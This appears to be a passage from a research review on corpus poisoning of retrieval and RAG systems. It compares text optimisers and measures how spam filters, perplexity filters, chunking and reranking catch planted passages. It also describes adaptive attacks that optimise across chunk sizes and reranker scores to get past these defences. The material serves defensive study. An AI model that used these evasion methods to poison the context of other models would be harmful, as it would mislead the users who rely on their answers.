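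The search method also affects how well these attacks work. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated their comparison of 14 text optimisers on four embedding models and found nearly the same ranking as for jailbreaks (rank correlation 0.94). PAL and MAC again performed best, and methods that reached a lower loss also placed more passages in the top ten. They note that research on corpus poisoning has mostly used weaker methods, so some retrievers may look safer than they are.

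Filters for unnatural text catch the crudest attacks. In *Order-Disorder*, a spam detector at one setting flagged 80% of passages with the query inserted but only 14% of those with optimised words. A stricter setting flagged 98% and 86% respectively, though Liu and colleagues caution that it may also flag more legitimate text. Keeping the added words natural makes the attack less effective. When they removed the parts of the attack that did this, the share of passages reaching MiniLM's top 50 rose from 10.2% to 27.8%, but human judges accepted only 12% of the altered passages as normal, down from 70%.

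Perplexity filters have more trouble detecting a few strange tokens in a long document. Li and colleagues' tokens raised the perplexity of every document they altered, but at most 11.4% of the altered documents in any collection exceeded the 100th highest perplexity among the originals. These figures are for whole documents. A filter that measured short stretches separately, like the one Jain and colleagues tested on prompts, would be harder to evade.

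Chunking, which splits documents into short pieces before embedding them, can also disrupt an attack. In Nie and colleagues' test, adding chunking and reranking cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box version from 88.2% to 13.3%. They attribute this partly to rerankers, which give higher ranks to passages that answer the question directly. But the comparison added both stages at once, so it can't separate their effects, and the rerankers in *Order-Disorder* readily promoted passages that contained the query. Chunking may explain much of the fall. When documents were split into 128-character pieces (about 20 words), the best piece of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question.

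The protection from chunking and reranking largely disappeared when the attacker planned for both. Nie and colleagues optimised passages over several chunk sizes and added a reranker's score to the objective, using surrogates from the same architecture family as the victim. With both stages in place, their attack succeeded on more than 88% of questions in each of the three datasets. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, success fell from 92.2% to 55.8% without the reranker term, and to 14.2% when they optimised only retrieval similarity. The attack still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time against four defences that filter or cross-check the retrieved text. GPT-4o had drafted each passage to answer the question before any optimisation. The tests of separate components did not include these unoptimised drafts, so it is again unclear how much plain relevance contributed.

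A reranker can lower a planted passage's rank, but it cannot restore a document that the retriever missed. When Li and colleagues added rerankers to two retrievers, hiding relevant documents still lowered the quality of the first 50 results on all four collections.

Defenders cannot test attacks from every possible surrogate, so Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a varied sample. They would measure each candidate's similarity to the victim with centred kernel alignment (CKA), then choose at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, with at least one above an upper threshold and at least one below a lower threshold. Similar surrogates should share many of the victim's weaknesses, and dissimilar ones may reveal others. For convolutional image networks, which mostly score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, they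 suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. The defender would then use a regression to estimate risk from the results, but the paper does not specify its form.

Cox and Bunzel wrote their proposal for image networks and report no experiments. Their thresholds may not suit text models, where the link between similarity and transfer is unreliable. It turned negative across model families in Wertheizer and colleagues' tests. For a retriever, a defender would also need to check that the adversarial passages work on the model used to create them, and to record the passages' ranks on the victim. Because the defender has the retriever's parameters, they can also attack it directly to find weaknesses that no available surrogate shares.
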